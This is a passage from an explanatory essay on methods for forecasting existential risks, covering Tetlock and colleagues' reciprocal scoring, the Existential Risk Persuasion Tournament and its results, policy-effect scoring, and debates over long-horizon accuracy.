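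Here *p* is the reader's forecast before reading the explanation, Δ is the change she makes afterward, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The formula is her squared error before reading minus her squared error after. If an explanation moves her from 20 to 40 percent and the event happens, her squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.36 and the writer gains 0.28. If the event doesn't happen, her squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.16 and the writer loses 0.12. On average, the writer gains 0.04 if the true chance is 40 percent and loses 0.04 if it is 20 percent, as the reader first forecast.

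The score is meant to discourage propaganda. A team might be tempted to exaggerate the speed of climate change to build support for a carbon tax, but its score would suffer if readers believed the exaggeration and their forecasts became less accurate. This protection depends on knowing the outcome, *y*, and for extinction by 2100 nobody will know *y* in time. On such long-range questions, organizers can see at once whether an explanation changed the other team's minds, but they can't distinguish a real victory from what Karger and colleagues call a hollow one, in which the winners' explanations make the losers' forecasts worse.

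### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was the main test of these ideas. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the participants faced 59 questions. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organizers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups argued again before everyone submitted new individual forecasts.

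Many of the questions would resolve too late for ordinary scoring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 percent of humanity within five years. These were the median estimates for 2100:

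| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but in relative terms they disagreed almost as much about nuclear war. Readers commenting on the announcement cite median extinction risks from nuclear war of 0.55 percent for the experts and 0.074 percent for the superforecasters. The experts' figure is about seven times as high, compared with about eight times for AI.

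Such small numbers may also depend on how the organizers asked for them. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, replying in the comments, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who either had thought about the risks before or were used to working with probabilities.

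Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. By the 2022 paper's reasoning, this is slight evidence for the lower estimates. But someone whose opinions are close to the group's can predict the group well just by assuming that others think as she does. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people strongly concerned about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, but this mistake about other participants doesn't necessarily mean they were wrong about AI.

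### Four months of argument

Neither side persuaded the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues think that people looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and did so more freely when they were less likely to be proved wrong. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Track records would not have helped participants decide whom to believe either. The two groups later proved about equally accurate overall on near-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

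Several participants blamed the format instead. In the comments on the announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details had faded. Teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another wanted live calls rather than written threads. Another commenter noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

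A smaller project gave people more time. In *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karger describes bringing together 22 people, half chosen because they worried about AI and half because they were skeptical. The worried group put the risk of extinction by 2100 at about 25 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.1 percent. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger says that by the end they mostly understood each other's arguments but had hardly converged. This makes poor engagement a weak explanation for the XPT's result.

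The same project tested whether near-term questions could settle the argument. Participants expected the best question resolving by 2030 to close about one percentage point of the roughly 25-point gap. One candidate was whether independent evaluators would find that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would have raised the skeptics' estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, but they thought a yes had only about a 1 percent chance.

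The groups agreed about more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both saw roughly a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important fields. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance, and the skeptics 30 percent, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, within the next 1,000 years. Much of their dispute was about which century the danger would come in, and a tree of events that all resolve by 2030 can do little to settle that.

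The XPT tried several parts of the 2022 plan. It mixed generalists with specialists, rewarded explanations, and paid people for predicting one another. But reciprocal scoring calls for separate, equally accurate teams, and the XPT's participants argued in shared groups. Its organizers asked experts to comment on the questions informally and did not use conditional trees. Nobody can yet apply the persuasiveness formula to questions about 2050 or 2100, so the tournament could show that explanations failed to persuade participants, but not whether participants should have been persuaded.

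### Estimating what a policy would do

For policies, Karger and colleagues propose a measure called absolute risk mitigation:

Absolute risk mitigation = (probability of the catastrophe without the policy) − (probability with it)

The policy score here follows the definition that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give in words. Their printed equation subtracts in the opposite order, which would give every helpful policy a negative score. They prefer an absolute measure because halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 prevents a hundred times as much expected harm as halving a risk of 1 in 100,000.

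Forecasters would estimate the effect of a policy on each branch of a tree and then combine the branches. Suppose a safety law left the chance of passing the programming test in the AI tree above at 50 percent but cut the risk on that branch from 13.4 to 10.4 percent. The overall risk would fall from 7.4 to 5.9 percent, so the law would score 1.5 points. If two teams disagreed about the law, they could compare their estimates for each branch to see whether they disagreed about how soon AI will be powerful or about what the law would do once it is.

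Dividing the score by cost gives the risk reduction per dollar, but the best policy also depends on the budget. Karger and colleagues imagine a $1 million policy that reduces risk by 1 percent, a $100 million policy that reduces it by 2 percent and a $1 billion policy that reduces it by 5 percent. The first is the most efficient, but a government that can spend $100 million and must pick one should choose the second.

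Forecasters would assume that each policy takes effect immediately, even though no real policy does. This avoids a problem with ordinary conditional forecasts. Suppose governments will ban a dangerous kind of virus research only after a serious accident. Someone who estimates the risk of a pandemic "if a ban passes" will give a high number, because a ban would mean that an accident had happened. The ban would look harmful even if it made everyone safer. If forecasters assume immediate adoption, the ban no longer implies an accident, and they don't have to predict whether politicians would ever agree to it.

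Nobody can check a forecast of a policy's effects, because the world will either have the policy or not, and nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. Even if a government adopts the policy later, forecasters were asked about immediate adoption. Two teams may agree only because they read the same models, as in the COVID-19 study, and Karger and colleagues accept that this is a more serious problem here than in the persuasion tournaments. They suggest checking that recommendations don't change with irrelevant details. For example, a team that supports a $10 billion asteroid-monitoring program when it already exists should support it equally when it is one proposal among many.

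### The projected gain

To estimate the total benefit, Karger and colleagues imagine an official worried about a 10 percent chance that a biological disaster will wipe out humanity by 2100. With ordinary expert advice, she picks a policy that reduces the risk by 2 points, to 8 percent. The authors suppose that better policy estimates would increase this reduction by 20 percent, better explanations by 25 percent, better questions by 10 percent and better forecasts by 30 percent:

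0.02 × 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.1 × 1.3 = 0.043

The risk would then fall by 4.3 points, to 5.7 percent. That is 2.3 points lower than with ordinary advice, which amounts to 23 million expected lives saved if a billion are at stake. Karger and colleagues call these effect sizes "guesswork".

The multiplication makes the result sensitive to each guess. If forecasts improved by only 10 percent, the paper's threshold for a first success, the reduction would be 3.6 points. If explanations also added nothing, it would be 2.9 points. The units are a deeper problem, because a forecast that is 30 percent more accurate need not lead anyone to a policy that is 30 percent more effective. McCaslin and colleagues measured how much forecasters expected to learn from questions, and the XPT measured how far people changed their minds, but neither result can be put into the formula.

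The projection also assumes that officials would act on the advice. The 2022 paper proposes a direct test, in which researchers would randomly assign policymakers to see either forecasts from highly rated trees or forecasts on questions collected from public websites, and compare how quickly their views changed. In 2024 Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that governments use forecasts all the time, such as a retail sales index he helps produce for discussions at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. He thought there was less evidence so far that subjective forecasts of geopolitical events had been useful. He said officials find it hard to rely on a number from strangers recruited online, and easier to trust analysts who can explain what is driving a decision.

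## How far the paper answers the doubts about long horizons

Karger and colleagues expected critics to object that accuracy falls too quickly over longer horizons for forecasting to be worth the money. They concede much of this but reply that governments don't need forecasts as far out as 2100 if they can change policy as news comes in. Forecasters would watch for trouble a few years ahead, officials would respond, and the process would repeat for as long as the danger lasted.

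Using short-range forecasts to warn of distant dangers works only if people can forecast well at short range, if the events they forecast signal the danger, and if there is still time to act once the signal comes. The IARPA contest gave good evidence of short-range skill, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock designed conditional trees to find the right events. Neither shows that there will be time to act, which is doubtful for some dangers.

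### Changing course as news arrives

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock cite an economic model from Millner and Heyen's *Prediction* (2021) for support. In the model, a rational decision maker adjusts to a changing environment but incurs a loss by adjusting. Millner and Heyen found that short-run predictability can matter much more than long-run predictability, even if the loss from adjusting is large, the distant future is very uncertain and the decision maker cares a great deal about it.

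A town that can raise its sea wall a little every year mainly needs to know how high the water will be next year, but a town that can build only once needs to know how high it will be when the wall wears out. In an article by the American Economic Association, Millner advises people to remember that "you can always adjust". This is reasonable advice about gradual climate change, but people can't adjust after extinction. Adjusting therefore works only for dangers that give some warning, and only with remedies that take effect within the warning time. Karger and colleagues note that a ban on risky virus research might help within months, while money for carbon capture or for AI alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend) may take much longer to have an effect. Someone has to start on the slow remedies before the short-range forecasts worsen.

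They also cite the surrogate index, a method that the economist Susan Athey and colleagues described in 2019. Researchers use it to estimate a program's effect on people's lives many years later by combining several early results into a prediction of the later one. To do this, they need records of other people whose early and late results are both known. No such records exist for extinction, so forecasters would have to judge for themselves how early signs relate to the final outcome, as they do when they fill in a conditional tree.

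### The usefulness formula

Karger and colleagues turn the trade-off between accuracy and warning time into a formula:

Usefulness = accuracy × time to act

Accuracy = starting accuracy × *d*^(√*t*)

Time to act = log √(1 + *t*) + 0.1

Here *t* is the number of years until the event, and *d* is a number between 0 and 1. The closer *d* is to 1, the more slowly accuracy fades. The authors don't give the base of the logarithm, but they keep both terms between 0 and 1, which over their 50-year horizon fits base 10 and not natural logarithms. With a starting accuracy of 1, the formula gives:

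| Years ahead | Time to act | Accuracy, *d* = 0.75 | Usefulness, *d* = 0.75 | Accuracy, *d* = 0.9 | Usefulness, *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 25 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Usefulness peaks at about 6 years when *d* is 0.75 and at about 25 years when *d* is 0.9. A lower starting accuracy would flatten the curves without moving their peaks. Karger and colleagues use 0.75 for forecasters scored on outcomes and 0.9 for those under reciprocal scoring, and they say both values are guesses.

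The curve for 0.9 barely falls after its peak. A forecast 50 years ahead is still 95 percent as useful as one 25 years ahead, and slightly more useful than one ten years ahead. Taken alone, this gives policymakers little reason to distrust very long-range forecasts, although Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock later advise them to do so. That advice fits better with their further assumption that the benefits of good questions, explanations and policy estimates also shrink as the horizon lengthens.

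The formula measures accuracy as improvement over complete ignorance, which in earlier tournaments meant answering 50 percent to every question. That standard is too easy to beat on questions about extinction, because as long as humanity survives, anyone who says 1 percent will score far better than someone who says 50, even without knowing anything about the risk. Karger and colleagues admit in a footnote that the zero point of this scale is hard to define for extreme events.

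The formula leaves out the ability to revise forecasts, which is very important to their argument. It rates a single forecast by its time horizon, whereas an official worried about 2050 can ask for a new forecast every year.

### Whether quick feedback would help

The argument that accuracy would decline more slowly over long horizons under reciprocal scoring rests on Tetlock's earlier research. He found that accuracy fell fastest among "hedgehogs", experts who reason from one big theory, when they made five-year forecasts in their own specialties. He thought the long wait for results made them bolder. Under reciprocal scoring, they would learn within days how well they had predicted the other team's forecasts, so Karger and colleagues expect them to be more careful.

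But suppose a team puts the chance of an engineered pandemic by 2045 at 5 percent, and learns the next day that the other team said 6. The members learn that they can predict their colleagues, but they get no new information about pandemics. If the right answer was 20 percent, the result will only make them more confident in a wrong estimate.

Quick scoring could still discourage a hedgehog from making a wild forecast. That would reduce the part of the decay caused by overconfidence, but not the part caused by the world's unpredictability. Moving *d* from 0.75 to 0.9 makes forecasts 25 years ahead about two and a half times as accurate, which is a lot to expect from curbing overconfidence alone. The experiments on reciprocal scoring can't show whether it has so large an effect, because the one with checkable answers covered less than four weeks.

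Karger and colleagues suggest a way to check distant forecasts without waiting for outcomes. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed that if a forecaster updates rationally, the squares of the changes in her probability should on average add up to the fall in her uncertainty, measured as *p*(1 − *p*). If she moves from 10 percent to 30 and back to 10, her squared changes total 0.08, but she is as uncertain as when she began. One such swing proves little, but if most forecasts about 2030 moved like this, policymakers would have good reason to distrust them. The test can't detect a forecaster who sticks to a wrong probability.

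### The dispute with Taleb

Nassim Taleb's objection concerns extreme events as well as long horizons. For some harms, such as deaths in wars, a single extreme event can outweigh all the ordinary ones, and a record of ordinary events is little help in estimating how likely the extreme one is. In 2022, he and several colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade" that used sports-like tournaments where it should have used the statistics of extremes.

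In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers fairly restate the worry that forecasting next year's global temperature 10 percent more accurately doesn't help if everyone misses a 1-in-10,000 chance of a sudden 3-degree jump. They reply that the IARPA contest was never about such events, since its organizers chose questions they thought had a 10 to 90 percent chance of resolving yes. They also concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to lose power as events become rarer, and that nobody has tested how rare events must be for this to happen.

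Karger and his colleagues reply that Taleb needs probabilities too. He and his colleagues accept that some warnings are frivolous, and someone has to decide which. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth. Taleb prefers making institutions "antifragile", so that they withstand shocks nobody predicted. Karger and his colleagues answer that this is extremely expensive, so governments must choose which shocks to prepare for, which requires judging how likely each one is. Tetlock and Taleb tried to write a joint paper in 2013 and gave up partly over this point.

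Tetlock, Lu and Mellers describe the two programs as complementary. Tetlock wants to distinguish real threats from false ones more accurately, while Taleb wants society to accept more false alarms. In their rough illustration, to catch 84 percent of real threats, superforecasters must also raise the alarm in 50 percent of harmless cases, and ordinary forecasters in 67 percent. This improvement is valuable when threats are common. But if only one case in 1,000 is a real threat, then at these rates about one superforecaster alarm in 600 is genuine, compared with one in 800 for ordinary forecasters, and neither would help an official much.

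Tetlock is right that people who refuse to state a probability still use one, but that doesn't show that anyone can estimate it well. On that question, his concession grants much of Taleb's argument. The reply is most persuasive for dangers that build up visibly. Early signs of COVID-19 appeared in the fall of 2019, and Tetlock, Lu and Mellers ask what a prudent American president would have done on learning that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1 to 10 percent.

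### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Better evidence on long horizons came from Tetlock's old questionnaires. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people similar questions, plus 40 about secessions and border changes. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers in 2022 and published the results in 2024. They used a Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, half the range of the version given earlier, so answering 50 percent every time earns 0.25.

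Specialists in nuclear proliferation scored an average of 0.034 across the three horizons, compared with 0.057 for the other participants (lower scores are better). At 25 years the specialists scored about 0.05, while someone who had always predicted no change would have scored 0.12. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50 percent chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others, so they were not simply alarmists.

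Expertise didn't help in forecasting border changes, where specialists averaged 0.097 and the rest 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance. Error also grew 2.5 times faster per additional year than it did for proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while no comparable science explains when countries break up.

The study was never a priority, and it had many flaws. The sample included only four proliferation specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997. Participants spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round anything below 5 percent down to zero. Zero made up 65 percent of all answers. Tetlock and colleagues had also picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

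The specialists may well have known more than the others, but the statistical evidence for this is also weaker than the reported *p*-value of less than 0.001 implies. The result for proliferation depends on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, the last two of which appeared in both questionnaires. The main test compares scores on 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as though they were independent, but the same countries appear repeatedly.

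Some of the error in the long-range forecasts came from mistakes in arithmetic. If a country has a 20 percent chance of going nuclear in five years and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Most people whose five-year forecasts were 10 percent or higher gave long-range forecasts lower than this formula implies. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula's results. Training might correct this kind of error even if nothing can make the world more predictable.

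The 1997 participants also estimated the chance of nuclear war. Proliferation specialists gave an 11 percent chance of one within 25 years, and the others gave 18 percent. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave 40 and 42 percent for the next 100 years, so knowing which group had been more accurate did not narrow the range of estimates for 2097.

### What the XPT's first results showed

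The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offered a more direct test. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarizes the scores. AI had advanced much faster than either group expected. These are the average probabilities that participants had given to what actually happened:

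| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the typical individual did no better than assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

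In 2022, Karger and colleagues hoped to use people's accuracy about early signs to decide whom to trust about 2030 or 2040. But in the XPT, the correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This doesn't prove that track records are useless. The organizers had not used conditional trees to choose the questions, and many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The four AI results all reflect one underlying surprise, and someone who correctly predicts how fast AI will improve can still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. But for now the track records can't settle the argument. The XPT left Tetlock with much the same puzzle about extinction as he once had about the cold war. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that Tetlock began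 studying forecasters because eminent analysts disagreed so fundamentally that he wondered what "expert" meant.

### Newer forecasts of AI

Superforecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and experts somewhat less. This matters for reciprocal scoring because the method depends on superforecasters and can't reveal an error that both teams share.

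Feedback from real events may work better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. The review recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, since nobody can yet score forecasts of artificial general intelligence itself.

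AI systems have meanwhile become good forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by a margin far too small to be significant. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, and that the open problem is how far this skill extends to other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. AI forecasters that are cheap to run could fill in thousands of conditional trees and update them every day, but we would still have to wait until 2050 to find out whether a forecast for that year was right.

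### Whether Tetlock changed his mind

Tetlock changed his mind only a little about how far ahead people can see. In the 2022 paper, he, Karger and Atanasov advise policymakers to rely on forecasts one to three years ahead, which can soon be checked against events, and on forecasts four to ten years ahead made under reciprocal scoring. They advise caution about very long-range forecasts, whatever the scoring method. They suggest treating human survival as a succession of problems lasting five to ten years each, and expect longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, to be hard to persuade.

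Still, forecasts four to ten years ahead reach past the point where Tetlock had said in 2015 that hardly anyone could do much better than chance. The paper's projections also assume that forecasts for 2040 will stay somewhat better than chance. Karger and colleagues had no new long-range results to justify this, only the hope that reciprocal scoring would slow the decline in accuracy. The main change since 2015, when Tetlock wanted to group small, answerable questions around the big ones, was that by 2022 he was willing to score people's judgments about the big questions themselves.

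The later study of the 1988 and 1997 forecasts gave Tetlock firmer grounds for optimism than anything in the paper. He and his colleagues write that believers in long-range forecasting can now claim systematic evidence of skill, where before they had only anecdotes. But they attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".
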